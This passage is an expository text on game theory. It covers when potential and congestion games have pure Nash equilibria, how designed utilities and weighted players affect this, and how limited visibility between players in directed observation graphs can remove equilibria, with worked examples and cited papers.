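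If a potential Φ exists, the sum must be zero, because the four steps lead back to the starting profile and so Φ must return to its starting value. The converse also holds, because any longer loop of switches breaks down into four-step cycles and loops in which only one player moves, and the changes around a one-player loop always cancel. So if every four-step cycle sums to zero, the total change between two profiles is the same along every route. We can then set Φ to 0 at one profile and define it at any other as the total change on the way there. Testing the five-player game for a potential means checking 80 cycles.

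A game can fail the test and still have pure equilibria. If we double team 2's payoffs in the rescue game, the sum becomes 2 − 6 + 3 − 4 = −5, but each team still prefers the same actions, so the equilibria don't change. The new game has a weighted potential, which means that when a player switches actions, the change in Φ equals the change in that player's utility times a positive constant, which can differ between players. Both arguments above still work because they depend only on whether a move raises or lowers Φ.

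### Congestion games and equal shares

The best-known family of games with a potential comes from Robert Rosenthal, who introduced congestion games in 1973. Each player chooses one or more resources, such as roads or rescue sites, and what a player gets from a resource depends only on the resource and on how many players use it. Let vᵣ(k) be the payoff to each of k players at resource r, and let nᵣ be the number of players there. Rosenthal's potential is

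Φ(a) = the sum over all resources r of vᵣ(1) + vᵣ(2) + … + vᵣ(nᵣ).

Suppose a player switches from resource r, which has k users, to resource s, which has m. The player's utility changes by vₛ(m + 1) − vᵣ(k). The switch also removes the last term, vᵣ(k), from the sum for r and adds vₛ(m + 1) to the sum for s, so Φ changes by the same amount. Every congestion game therefore has a pure equilibrium. The payoffs need not fall as a resource becomes more crowded, and players may have different sets of resources to choose from.

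*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* applies this result to designed utilities. If each site's welfare depends only on how many players are there, and the designer sets players' utilities by a rule that also depends only on that number, the game is a congestion game. Marginal contribution is one such rule. Under it, the k-th term for a site in Rosenthal's potential is the welfare that the k-th player adds there, so the site's terms add up to its welfare and the potential equals W.

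Another such rule is the equal-share utility, which divides each site's welfare equally among the players there. With diminishing returns, the average contribution at a site is at least the last player's contribution, so each player receives at least their marginal contribution. The shares also add up to exactly the welfare. The game is therefore both a valid utility game and a congestion game, but its potential is no longer the welfare function.

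Suppose the north site has five stranded people instead of three, and the south site still has two. If both teams go north, each receives 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would get in the south. If they split up, the southern team gains by going north. The only pure equilibrium therefore has both teams in the north, with a welfare of 5, although splitting up would give 7. Rosenthal's potential is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 when both go north and 5 + 2 = 7 when they split up, so maximising the potential does not maximise welfare here. If each team instead received its marginal contribution, both ways of splitting up would be equilibria.

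But equal shares are better in Marden and Roughgarden's three-site example. Player 2 would leave site 3 for a half-share of site 2, worth about 0.71, and player 1 would then move to site 1. The best outcome is the only remaining pure equilibrium.

A third option is to give every player the welfare W as their utility. W is then a potential, and any profile that maximises it is an equilibrium. But, as Marden and Roughgarden note, players need to know the whole profile to work out their own utility, whereas the other two rules require only information about the sites a player uses.

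### When players have different weights

Rosenthal's argument requires players to be interchangeable in their effect on a resource. Suppose two sites have four stranded people each, and two boats must each choose a site. The small boat can carry one person and the large boat three, so together they always rescue four. Under equal shares, each boat receives 2 if they go to the same site. If they split up, the small boat receives 1 and the large boat 3. The small boat therefore does better when they are together and the large boat does better when they are apart, so no pure equilibrium exists. Every outcome again has the highest possible welfare. This game isn't a valid utility game, because the large boat receives only 2 when the boats are together, while its marginal contribution is 3.

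Something similar happens in weighted congestion games, where the cost of a resource depends on the total weight of its users. The example below is a small case of a construction in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020). There are two main roads, M and M′, and two side roads, S and S′. A road carrying total weight x costs each user x if it is a main road and 4x²/9 if it is a side road. A heavy player of weight 1 uses either M and S or M′ and S′. A light player of weight 1/2 uses either M and S′ or M′ and S. The players always share exactly one road, and either player can switch to change whether that road is a main road or a side road.

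| | Heavy player's cost | Light player's cost |
|---|---|---|
| They share a main road | 1.5 + 0.44 = 1.94 | 1.5 + 0.11 = 1.61 |
| They share a side road | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |

The heavy player prefers to share a main road and the light player prefers to share a side road, so one of them always wants to switch. If both had weight 1, both would prefer to share a main road, at a cost of 2.44 each instead of 2.78, and pure equilibria would exist.

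With unequal weights, Rosenthal's sum depends on the order in which we count the players. Suppose players of we 1 and 0.5 share a road that costs x². Counting the heavy player first gives 1² + 1.5² = 3.25, but counting the light player first gives 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5. If the road costs x instead, we can make the sum independent of order by multiplying each term by the weight of the player who is joining. Both orders then give 1.75, since 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5. For x², the weighted sums still differ: 2.125 with the heavy player first and 2.375 with the light player first.

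*Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games* (Harks, Klimm and Matuschke, 2020) determines exactly which costs guarantee a pure equilibrium whatever sets of resources the players may choose from. With weighted players and continuous costs, the costs must be either linear in the weights, apart from a fixed amount, or exponential with the same exponent for every resource. In the linear case, traffic on one resource may also affect the cost of another, as long as the effect is equally strong in both directions. Restricting the players' choices can also help. The paper cites earlier work by Igal Milchtaich showing that weighted games in which each player uses a single resource have pure equilibria, unless the players also have different cost functions.

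Outside these cases, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can decide every case unless P = NP. An alternative is to accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can reduce their cost by more than a given factor. In the road example, the heavy player saves less than 3% by switching, but in other games the saving can be much larger. According to Christodoulou and colleagues, games whose costs are polynomials of degree d always have a pure equilibrium to within a factor of d, but for large d some have none to within a factor of √d/(2 ln d).

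### When a potential is necessary

A single game can have a pure equilibrium without having a potential. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies has an extra action that always gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 1 will choose it, which produces a pure equilibrium, but the cycle among the other four cells still rules out a potential. However, a designer often needs a payment rule that works in every game where it might be used because, as Marden and Roughgarden point out, the designer generally doesn't know in advance which actions will be available to the players.

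Such a designer cannot avoid potentials in a broad class of games. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) considers games in which total welfare is the sum of the welfare at each resource, and a rule divides each resource's welfare among its users according to who they are. For fixed welfare functions, the rules that guarantee a pure equilibrium for every possible set of resources and actions are exactly the generalised weighted Shapley values, possibly calculated from a different welfare function than the actual one. All of these rules give the game at least a weighted potential.

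The ordinary Shapley value gives each player at a resource their average marginal contribution over all possible orders of arrival. If welfare depends only on the number of players, this is an equal share. In the boat example the two rules differ. The small boat adds one person and the large boat adds three, whichever arrives first, so the Shapley value gives them 1 and 3 at either site. Neither boat then has a reason to move, so every profile is a pure equilibrium.

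Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also show that the same rules can be written as weighted marginal contributions to a suitable welfare function. These are much easier to compute, but the designer has less control over how close the payments come to the actual welfare. If the payments must add up to the actual welfare exactly, the designer has to use a generalised weighted Shapley value of that welfare function. The boats under equal shares have a common objective and divide all of the welfare, but they still have no pure equilibrium. To guarantee one in every game of this class, the designer must derive all the players' utilities from a single function, so that any move that benefits a player also raises that function.

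## How can hiding some players' actions remove every pure equilibrium?

Suppose three players each choose one of two resources, A or B. Welfare is the number of resources that at least one player chooses, and each player's utility is their marginal contribution to welfare. When players see all the others' actions, a player gets 1 if nobody else chose their resource and 0 otherwise.

If all three choose the same resource, each gets 0 and could get 1 by switching. If they split two against one, the lone player would fall from 1 to 0 by switching, and the other two each get 0 on either resource. All six such splits are therefore pure equilibria, and each has a welfare of 2, the highest possible.

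### Three players in a ring

Now let player 1 see only player 3, player 2 see only player 1, and player 3 see only player 2. The observation graph is then a ring of three arrows, compared with six arrows when every player sees both others. Players treat anyone they can't see as absent, so each perceives a utility of 1 when on a different resource from the player they see, and 0 when on the same one.

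In a pure equilibrium, each of the three players would have to choose a different action from the player they see. If player 1 chooses A, player 2 must choose B, and player 3 must then choose A. But player 1 sees player 3 choose A and would rather switch to B. Starting with player 1 on B leads to the same contradiction, so the ring has no pure equilibrium.

The table follows the players as they move. If all three start on the same resource, any single move takes them into this cycle.

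| Resources of players 1, 2, 3 | Who perceives a gain from switching | Next profile |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | Player 2 | A, B, B |
| A, B, B | Player 3 | A, B, A |
| A, B, A | Player 1 | B, B, A |
| B, B, A | Player 2 | B, A, A |
| B, A, A | Player 3 | B, A, B |
| B, A, B | Player 1 | A, A, B |

In the first row, player 2 sees player 1 on A and believes that B is free, although player 3 is already there. If player 2 could also see player 3, player 2 would know that switching gains nothing. Welfare stays at 2 throughout the cycle. The perceived game is still finite, so it has a mixed equilibrium.

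Southwell, Huang and Shou (2018), in *Congestion Games on Weighted Directed Graphs, with Applications to Spectrum Sharing*, use the same triangle for players who suffer congestion from whoever is linked to them. They point out that the strength of the links doesn't matter, and that no ring with an odd number of players has a pure equilibrium. The resources can also differ in value. If B were worth 2 and A were worth 1, each player would still want the resource that the player they see isn't using. A ring with an even number of players does have a pure equilibrium, in which they alternate between A and B. The three players would also have one if there were a third resource, since each could then take a different one.

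### Why one-way visibility destroys the potential

When every player sees all the others' actions, welfare is a potential function for this game. The four-step cycle test shows why this fails in the ring. In the test, all three players start on A, then players 1 and 2 take turns switching while player 3 stays on A.

| Move | Change in the mover's utility, full view | Change in the mover's utility, ring |
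|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes from A to B | +1 | +1 |
| Player 2 goes from A to B | 0 | −1 |
| Player 1 goes from B to A | 0 | −1 |
| Player 2 goes from B to A | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | −2 |

In the ring, player 1 can't see player 2, so player 1's utility doesn't depend on player 2's action, and the two changes in player 1's utility cancel. Player 2 follows player 1 to B and then back to A, losing 1 each time, and nothing offsets these losses.

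Any one-way link between two players also rules out a potential, unless the seeing player's gain from each switch is the same whatever the other does. If the gain from some switch varies, the seeing player's changes don't all cancel, and the other player's changes can't offset what is left because they always cancel among themselves.

But a game without a potential can still have a pure equilibrium. The ring has none, but if player 1 could no longer see player 3, it would be an equilibrium for player 1 to choose A, player 2 B and player 3 A. The cycle would still sum to −2, so the game would still have no potential. Adding an arrow to the ring can also create an equilibrium. If player 1 sees player 2 as well as player 3, the same profile is an equilibrium, because player 1 sees that each resource already has another player on it.

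### One missing arrow can be enough

The extra arrow restores an equilibrium here, but not in every game. When players can cover several sites at once, hiding one player's action from one other player can remove every pure equilibrium.

Suppose three players each choose side A or side B. For each pair of players, each side has one site that only those two can cover. The sites for players 1 and 3 are worth 3 each, those for players 1 and 2 are worth 2 each, and those for players 2 and 3 are worth 1 each. A player covers both of their sites on the side they choose, and receives their marginal contribution to the total value covered. When every player sees the others' actions, player 1 on A and the other two on B is a pure equilibrium. For example, player 3 shares a site worth 1 with player 2, but would share a site worth 3 with player 1 after switching to A.

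Now hide player 1's action from player 3 and leave the other five arrows in place.

- Player 3 expects 3 from the site shared with player 1 on either side, so only the other site matters, and player 3 avoids player 2.
- Player 1 sees both of the others. Avoiding player 3 is worth 3 and avoiding player 2 is worth only 2, so player 1 always avoids player 3.
- Player 2 also sees both of the others, and always avoids player 1, because 2 is more than 1.

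These are the three requirements of the ring, and two sides can't satisfy them all. Players 1 and 2 have more information than they had in the ring, but given the site values, they act on only part of it.

### Graphs in which players can settle in order

A loop in an observation graph is a route that follows the arrows and returns to where it started. If there are no loops, the players can be ordered so that each sees only earlier ones. They then choose in that order, each taking a best response to the earlier choices they can see. No player wants to change their choice afterwards, because they can't see anyone who chooses later. The result is a pure equilibrium, whatever the utilities are. Southwell and colleagues prove this for their congestion games and note that it also gives a fast way to find an equilibrium.

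Collins and colleagues show how few arrows an equilibrium may need. In their games, each player covers one resource, and welfare is the total value of the covered resources. They assume that the players can spread out so that no two share a resource, and that no player has two equally valuable options. With full view, such a game always has a strict equilibrium in which no two players share a resource. In a strict equilibrium, any player who switched would be worse off.

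In the minimal graph for a strict equilibrium, player i sees player j only if j is on a resource that i could use and that is worth more than i's own. Suppose three players can each use any of three resources, worth 3, 2 and 1, and each is on a different one. The player on the best resource sees nobody, the player on the middle one sees the player on the best, and the player on the worst sees both of the others. The graph can't contain a loop because each player sees only those on better resources.

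With this graph, the chosen equilibrium is the only pure one. Collins and colleagues prove that deleting any of the graph's arrows stops the profile from being an equilibrium, while adding arrows never does. The graph for three sites has three arrows, as many as the ring, so the arrangement of the arrows makes the difference. The original ring does not meet their assumptions, because three players cannot spread out over two resources.

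Graphs with blind and isolated players can contain loops because the remaining players see one another, but settling the players' actions in order still works. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, consider resource allocation games in which welfare and utilities depend only on how many players use each resource. Their "normal" players see one another and the blind players, but not the isolated ones.

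Blind and isolated players see nobody, so the value they perceive in each action never changes, and they can choose first. Every normal player then counts the same number of blind players at each resource. The normal players are left with an ordinary congestion game in which some resources already have users. If all normal players share the same rule, Rosenthal's potential gives this game a pure equilibrium, whichever rule the designer has chosen.

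### Two-way visibility and linear costs

Loops are also harmless in some games if every link is two-way. In *Graphical Congestion Games* (2011), Vittorio Bilò, Angelo Fanelli, Michele Flammini and Luca Moscardelli study congestion games with linear costs. A resource with k users costs each of them αk + β, where α and β depend on the resource, but players count only themselves and the users they know about. If all links are two-way, the game has this potential:

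Φ = the sum over all resources of α × (users + linked pairs among the users) + β × users.

A player who joins a resource and sees k others there expects a cost of α(k + 1) + β. The move adds one user and k linked pairs, so Φ rises by the same amount. If a link were one-way, only one of the two players would include the other in their expected cost, so Φ would no longer match both players' costs.

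An equilibrium always exists if the links are two-way or the graph has no loops, but may not exist on other directed graphs. *On Multidimensional Congestion Games* (2020) summarizes this by stating that equilibria always exist if and only if the graph is undirected or acyclic. That condition is slightly too strict when applied to each individual graph. Suppose player 1 sees no one, and players 2 and 3 see player 1 and each other. This graph is neither undirected nor acyclic, because it has a one-way link and a loop. But player 1 can choose first, which only adds a fixed amount to the costs of players 2 and 3. They still have a potential, so an equilibrium exists.

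A graph is unsafe for these games if it has a one-way arrow that lies on a loop. Without such an arrow, the players form groups whose internal links are all two-way, and the groups can settle in order because each has a potential once the earlier groups have chosen.

If a loop contains a one-way arrow, some game on that graph has no pure equilibrium. We can build one in the same way as the example with one missing arrow. Starting from the one-way link, each successive pair around the loop shares a less valuable site, so every player cares most about the player before them. If the loop has an even number of players, we swap the two sides for one of the pairs, so that one player wants to match and the rest want to differ. At most two players can meet at any site, so the same comparisons arise if each site has a linear cost instead of a value.

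Two-way links also guarantee a pure equilibrium in linear games when players have different weights. *On Multidimensional Congestion Games* credits this result to Dimitris Fotakis and colleagues, and applies it to players in separate clusters. For example, specialised shops may compete only with shops of their own kind and with shopping centres, while shopping centres compete with everybody. These links are all two-way, so the game has a pure equilibrium if costs are linear.

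If costs aren't linear, two players who see each other may still affect each other unequally. Suppose player 2 sees players 1 and 3, each of them sees only player 2, and a resource costs x² for a player who counts x users, including themselves. If players 2 and 3 already use it and player 1 joins, player 2's cost rises from 4 to 9. Player 2's presence raises player 1's cost only from 1 to 4. The potential function for linear costs works only if these two effects are equal.

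### Other payoffs on two-way graphs

Only some of the other users affect a given wireless user, because a channel can serve several users at once if they are far enough apart. In *Spectrum Sharing as Network Congestion Games* (Ahmad, Tekin and colleagues, 2009), each user chooses one channel, and interference is mutual. A user's payoff falls or stays the same as more interfering neighbours use that channel, and payoffs may differ between users.

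With two channels, users who move one at a time always reach a pure equilibrium. The number of a user's neighbours on channel A determines the number on channel B, so each user prefers A as long as the number of neighbours there stays below some threshold. A linear cost plus a fixed personal cost for each channel can produce any threshold, so the argument for linear costs also shows that an equilibrium exists here.

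With three channels, users can end up back where they started even though every move raises the mover's payoff. In one of the paper's examples, four users return to their original channels after 11 such moves. The paper still proves that equilibria exist on trees, and on rings where all users have the same payoffs. It conjectures that every graph with two-way links has an equilibrium. Southwell and colleagues report that Tekin, Liu and co-authors later disproved this with a game of five players and three resources in which payoffs differ between players.

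The difficulty disappears if every channel is equally good, because a user then moves only to meet less interference. Since links are two-way, each move reduces the neighbours' combined interference by as much as the user's own. Total interference therefore falls with each move, so the moves must stop. Southwell and colleagues extend this result to links of different strengths. They also show that a pure equilibrium exists whenever the graph is a tree, ignoring the direction of its arrows, even if payoffs differ between players and between resources.

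Payoffs that rise and then fall as more users share a channel can remove every pure equilibrium, even with two channels and mutual links. In another example from Ahmad and colleagues, user 3 interferes with users 1 and 2, who don't interfere with each other. A user who counts one, two or three users on their channel, including themselves, gets 2, 5 or 3 on channel 1 and 4, 6 or 1 on channel 2. Users 1 and 2 each do better on whichever channel user 3 is using. Once both are there, user 3 does better by switching channels, and they do better by following, so there is no pure equilibrium.

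### Sharing games in directed networks

The parity problem of the ring also arises when the arrows describe who can help whom. In *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025) study players who can either buy a good or hope that someone shares it with them. Buying costs c, which is between 0 and 1, while a player loses 1 by going without the good and nothing by getting it from someone else. An arrow from i to j means i can share with j. Each buyer must choose k players to share with, or share with everyone their arrows point to if there are fewer than k.

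Suppose there are three players, x, y and z, where x can share only with y, y only with z, and z only with x. At least one player must buy in a pure equilibrium, since otherwise everyone would lose 1 and could do better by paying c. If x buys, y doesn't need to. Then z gets nothing from y and has to buy, but z can share with x, so x shouldn't have bought. So there is no pure equilibrium.

If sharing is unlimited, the buyers in a pure equilibrium form a kernel, which means that no buyer has an arrow to another buyer and every non-buyer has an arrow from at least one buyer. A graph with only two-way links always has a kernel, but one with some one-way links may not.

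Suppose k = 1 and the graph is strongly connected, meaning that you can get from any player to any other by following arrows. Deligkas and colleagues use a result from graph theory to show that a pure equilibrium then exists exactly when some strongly connected part of the graph has an even number of players. The three-player ring has no such part. If y can also share with x, then x and y form one, and there is an equilibrium in which y and z buy and y shares with x. Neither buyer could have avoided paying, because x and z don't share with y, and y doesn't share with z.

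For k = 1, an efficient method can decide whether a strongly connected graph has a pure equilibrium. In general the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed equilibrium is easy to check. For every k of 2 or more, it stays NP-complete even on strongly connected graphs.

### The utility rule matters as well as the graph

Singh and Brown note that whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on the combination of the observation graph and the designer's utility rule.

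In the ring, for example, a player under equal shares perceives a payoff of 1 when alone on a resource and 1/2 when sharing it, so each player wants to differ from the one they see, and no pure equilibrium exists. If the designer instead tells players to ignore one another and value each resource at its full worth, every player has a best action that doesn't depend on anyone else, so a pure equilibrium exists on any graph. Singh and Brown call this the communication-denied rule. When A and B are worth the same, all eight profiles are equilibria under this rule, including those that leave one resource uncovered.

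Pure equilibria are also easier to obtain when players want to match those they see. In a ring where each player gets 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, whether the number of players is odd or even. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2019) studies such games with more general payoffs, in which a player receives the total weight of the arrows from players who chose the same option, plus a possible private bonus for that option.

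With two options, red and blue, every graph has a pure equilibrium, which players can reach in two stages. First, players switch from blue to red, one at a time, until nobody else gains by doing so. Then players switch from red to blue in the same way. Each switch to blue makes blue more attractive to whoever sees it, so nobody on blue wants to switch to red. With n players, this takes at most 2n moves.

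With three or more options, even a directed ring may have no pure equilibrium. Apt and colleagues prove that a ring always has one if at most two players have bonuses, or if at most two links have a weight other than 1. They also found rings that exceed both limits and have no pure equilibrium. If every link is two-way and equally strong in both directions, these games have a potential.

Linking players together can also create a pure equilibrium. *Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks* (Davis, Goldman and colleagues, 2011) studies two-player games placed on a network, where each player must use the same action against all their neighbours. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium with two players, but on a triangle it has one in which the three players choose rock, paper and scissors, one each. Each player then beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and no switch would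 let them beat both.

### How often random games have a pure equilibrium

One way to measure how often a game has no pure equilibrium is to fix a network and draw the payoffs at random. *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games* (Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel, 2014) does this for games where each player has two actions and a payoff that depends on their own action and their neighbours' actions. All links are two-way. Every payoff is an independent draw from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

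On average, such a game has exactly one pure equilibrium, whatever the network. Each of the 2ⁿ profiles is an equilibrium with probability 1/2ⁿ, because each player's action is a best response with probability 1/2. But the distribution of equilibria varies greatly despite this fixed average.

If everyone is linked to everyone else, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players grows. The probability of having at least one therefore approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

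At the other extreme, suppose 100 players form 50 separate pairs. Each pair has opposed interests of the matching-pennies kind with probability 1/8, and the whole game has a pure equilibrium only if none of the pairs has such a conflict. The probability of that is (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.1%. The average number of pure equilibria is still one, because the few games that have any tend to have a great many.

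Daskalakis and colleagues find the same effect in networks where each pair of players is linked with a fixed probability, independently of other pairs.

| Links in the network | Probability of a pure equilibrium as n grows |
|---|---|
| Almost none in the whole network | Close to 1 |
| Many in total, but fewer than about ½ log n per player | Approaches 0 |
| More than about 2 log n per player | Approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63% |

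For 1,000 players, the two thresholds are about 3.5 and 14 links per player. The paper leaves open what happens between them.

Sparse networks can lack a pure equilibrium because of small local conflicts. Two linked players may have payoffs that make them play matching pennies with each other whatever their other neighbours do, and a single such pair rules out a pure equilibrium for the whole game. If both players have few neighbours, the probability of this is small but doesn't shrink as the network grows, so a large network will almost certainly contain such a pair. With more neighbours, the conflict becomes much less likely because it has to persist through every combination of the other neighbours' actions. Such a pair is also a short proof that no pure equilibrium exists, and there is an algorithm that usually finds such a pair in large sparse networks.

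These probabilities don't apply to designed utilities, which are far from independent. Southwell and colleagues simulated 1,000 random congestion games with six players, three resources and one-way or unequal links. Players who moved at random whenever they could gain reached a pure equilibrium within 10,000 steps in 997 games. Two of the other three games had no pure equilibrium, and in the third the players became trapped in a cycle although an equilibrium existed. On 1,000 random two-way graphs, the players always reached an equilibrium within 15 steps. Payoffs differed between players and between resources in all of these games, so equilibria were not guaranteed even with two-way links. Missing equilibria therefore seem to be rare in congestion games of this size.

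### How hard it is to tell whether one exists

There may be no quick way to tell whether a particular game with loops has a pure equilibrium. Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, consider graphical games, in which each player's utility can be any function of their own action and those of the players they see. Georg Gottlob and colleagues had proved that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even if neighbourhoods contain at most three players. Apt and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete for the simple utilities in their coordination games, even without weights or bonuses.

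Jiang and Safari determine which graphs make the problem easy. They first remove any player whom nobody sees, since such a player can always choose last without affecting anyone else's choice. This may leave other players unseen, so they repeat the step until no unseen players remain. In a graph without loops, this removes every player, which again shows that such a graph always allows a pure equilibrium.

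Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Suppose there is a limit on how many others each player sees. Jiang and Safari prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, an efficient method then exists for a family of graphs exactly when the treewidth of what remains also stays below some limit.

A ring has a treewidth of 2, however long it is. A ring of 100 players with two actions each has about 10³⁰ profiles, but instead of checking them all, we can fix player 1's action, work out the best responses one by one around the ring, and check whether player 1's action is a best response to the last one. If there are ties, each step keeps a set of possible actions instead of a single one. In a square grid where neighbours see each other, the treewidth grows with the side length, so no efficient method can cover all grids under the same assumptions.

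## Does Nash's theorem still apply when players ignore what they cannot see?

Yes, if the game is finite. Replacing each utility with the perceived utility changes the numbers in the payoff table, but not the players or their actions. The perceived game is therefore another finite game, so by Nash's theorem it has a mixed equilibrium, whatever the observation graph. For the two rescue teams, if neither sees the other, the table becomes:

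| | Team 2 goes north | Team 2 goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 goes north | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Team 1 goes south | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Team 1 ignores where team 2 goes, so its payoff is the same within each row. The only equilibrium has both teams in the north, and it happens to be pure.

The perceived game can lose other properties of the original. When both teams go north, their perceived utilities add up to 6 while welfare is 3, which violates Vetta's third condition. Grimsman and colleagues (2022) note that a valid utility game always has a mixed equilibrium. Any finite game has one, whether or not it meets Vetta's conditions.

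Applying the theorem to a perceived game takes three things:

- Every player has finitely many actions. Hiding players from one another doesn't affect this.
- Every utility has a value when the unseen players are absent. The original matching pennies table has no entry for a player who shows a coin alone, so a designer would have to add one. In their 2020 paper, Grimsman and colleagues avoid the problem by letting every player opt out. Any number will do for existence, although the choice can affect where the equilibria are.
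- Players average over the mixed strategies of those they see. The probabilities of unseen players drop out of the calculation.

Seeing a player who randomises means taking account of their probabilities, not the action they end up with. If player 2 could wait for player 1's actual choice before acting, they would be playing a different, sequential game.

### The mixed equilibrium of the ring

In the three-player ring, each player sees only the player before them and perceives a utility of 1 for choosing a different action from that player and 0 otherwise. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the players choose A. Player 2 expects a utility of 1 − p₁ from A and p₁ from B.

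If all three probabilities are 1/2, every player expects 1/2 from either resource. Nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

It is also the only equilibrium. If p₁ were above 1/2, player 2 would choose B for certain, player 3 would then choose A for certain, and player 1 would choose B for certain, so p₁ would be 0, a contradiction. If p₁ were below 1/2, the same steps with A and B swapped would make it 1, also a contradiction. So p₁ must be 1/2, and the same argument starting from player 2 or player 3 gives p₂ = p₃ = 1/2.

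In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues study a version of this ring with unequal payoffs, where resource A is worth 1 and resource B is worth M ≥ 1. A player is indifferent between the two when the player they see chooses A with a probability p that satisfies 1 − p = Mp, so in equilibrium everyone chooses A with probability 1/(M + 1). This equilibrium is also unique on any ring with an odd number of players.

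*A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves a similar result for rings in which each player has m actions. Each player has a single best response to each action of the previous player, and these best responses are all different. Following them once around the ring leads from any action of player 1 to an action of player 1, possibly the same one. If repeated trips pass through all m actions, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose all their actions with equal probability. In the three-player ring, one trip leads from A to B and the next from B to A, so the condition holds. With four players, one trip leads from A back to A, so the condition fails. It has to fail, because rings with an even number of players have pure equilibria.

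The proof counts the actions that each player uses. Players use only the answers to the previous player's most likely actions, so the count can't rise from one player to the next. It can't fall either, because it must return to its starting value after a full trip around the ring. Each player must therefore be equally likely to play each action they use, and a full trip must take player 1's used actions back to the same set. Under the condition, only the full set of m actions has that property.

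### Infinite action sets

When players have infinitely many actions, Glicksberg's theorem replaces Nash's. It requires the perceived payoffs to be continuous, which they may not be even if the original payoffs are.

Suppose two firms divide a market worth 4 in proportion to what they spend on advertising. Firm 1 spends an amount x between 0 and 1, firm 2 spends an amount y between 1 and 2, and firm 1 earns 4x/(x + y) − x. Firm 2's profit has the same form. Both profits are continuous because x + y is never below 1, and both firms spending 1 is a pure equilibrium. If firm 1 can't see firm 2, it expects to win the whole market with any positive spending and none of it otherwise, so its perceived profit is 4 − x for positive x but 0 at x = 0. Firm 1 would like to spend the smallest positive amount, but there isn't one, so the perceived game has no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

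This can't happen if the payoffs are continuous and being absent has the same effect as some available action. Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin (2018), in *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games*, consider users of a social network who each choose a level of activity a, from 0 up to some limit. A user's payoff is

αa − a²/2 + ax,

where α measures how much the user enjoys being active alone, and x is a weighted sum of the activity of the users who affect them. An absent user counts as one with zero activity. Hiding users from one another only removes terms from x, and each payoff stays continuous and concave in the user's own activity. By Rosen's theorem, these games therefore have a pure equilibrium on every observation graph, including rings with an odd number of players.

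### Equilibria of the perceived game and of the true game

An equilibrium of the perceived game need not be an equilibrium of the true one. For example, when two rescue teams that cannot see each other both go north, each is content with its choice only because it ignores the other. The table shows team 1's utilities when team 2 is in the north.

| Team 1's action | Perceived utility | True utility |
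|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 0 |
| South | 2 | 2 |

If team 1 learned where team 2 was, it would go south and raise its true utility from 0 to 2.

The ring's mixed equilibrium is a true equilibrium when A and B are worth the same. Players perceive an expected utility of 1/2, but it is really 1/4, because both of the other players must be on the other resource. They overestimate A and B equally, so learning about the third player would give them no reason to switch. If B is worth 2 and A is worth 1, each player chooses A with probability 1/3 and perceives an expected utility of 2/3 from either resource. The true expected utilities are 1 × (2/3)² = 4/9 for A and 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 for B, so a player who learned about the third player would always choose A.

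Such surprises can't occur in a Nash equilibrium as usually interpreted. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) divides any equilibrium concept into a rule for choosing well given a conjecture about the other players, and a condition on that conjecture. In a Nash equilibrium, the conjecture must be correct. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* notes that if the players' strategies and rationality are common knowledge, the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium. By contrast, in an equilibrium of the perceived game, players are right about those they see but respond as if everyone else were doing nothing.

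### Is it arbitrary to treat unseen players as absent?

One objection is that a pilot who loses radio contact doesn't conclude that the other aircraft have vanished. Grimsman and colleagues' two readings, that players are unaware of the others or assume they have opted out, only partly answer this. The first suits a player who never knew about the others, but not one who has just lost contact with them. The second gives the player a false belief. That belief is also hard to justify in the rescue game, because a team that tosses a coin between north and south does better on average than it would by staying at home, whatever the other team does.

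A better defence is that the players are often machines. A perceived utility is then a rule the designer programs for when messages stop arriving, and it doesn't have to express a belief. Hill and colleagues used it this way in 2026, having blind agents act as though the others were absent. But a designer could program some other rule. In 2020, Grimsman and colleagues themselves called the assumption "merely one possibility" and said the best way to model unseen players was an open question.

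*Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (2026) describes one alternative. Players use the actual mixed strategies of those they are linked to, and assume that each unlinked player follows the average strategy of all the unlinked players. For two unlinked rescue teams, the average covers only one team, so it is exact and the rule restores the original game with its two pure equilibria. With more unseen players, the average can mislead. If one unseen player is always on A and another is always on B, a player who averages them believes that each is on A half the time, and so expects A to be free one time in four when it never is.

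An equilibrium still exists under this rule, although Nash's theorem doesn't cover the rule directly because the payoffs no longer come from a fixed table of pure profiles. Nash's 1950 proof still works, since it requires only that a player's expected payoff be linear in their own probabilities and continuous in everyone else's, and both remain true here. Brown and colleagues' rules, in which players use the largest, smallest or mean payoff that an unseen player could cause, do give a fixed table, so the theorem applies to them directly. The objection is therefore about which equilibria the model predicts, since at least one exists under any of these rules.

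### Self-confirming equilibrium

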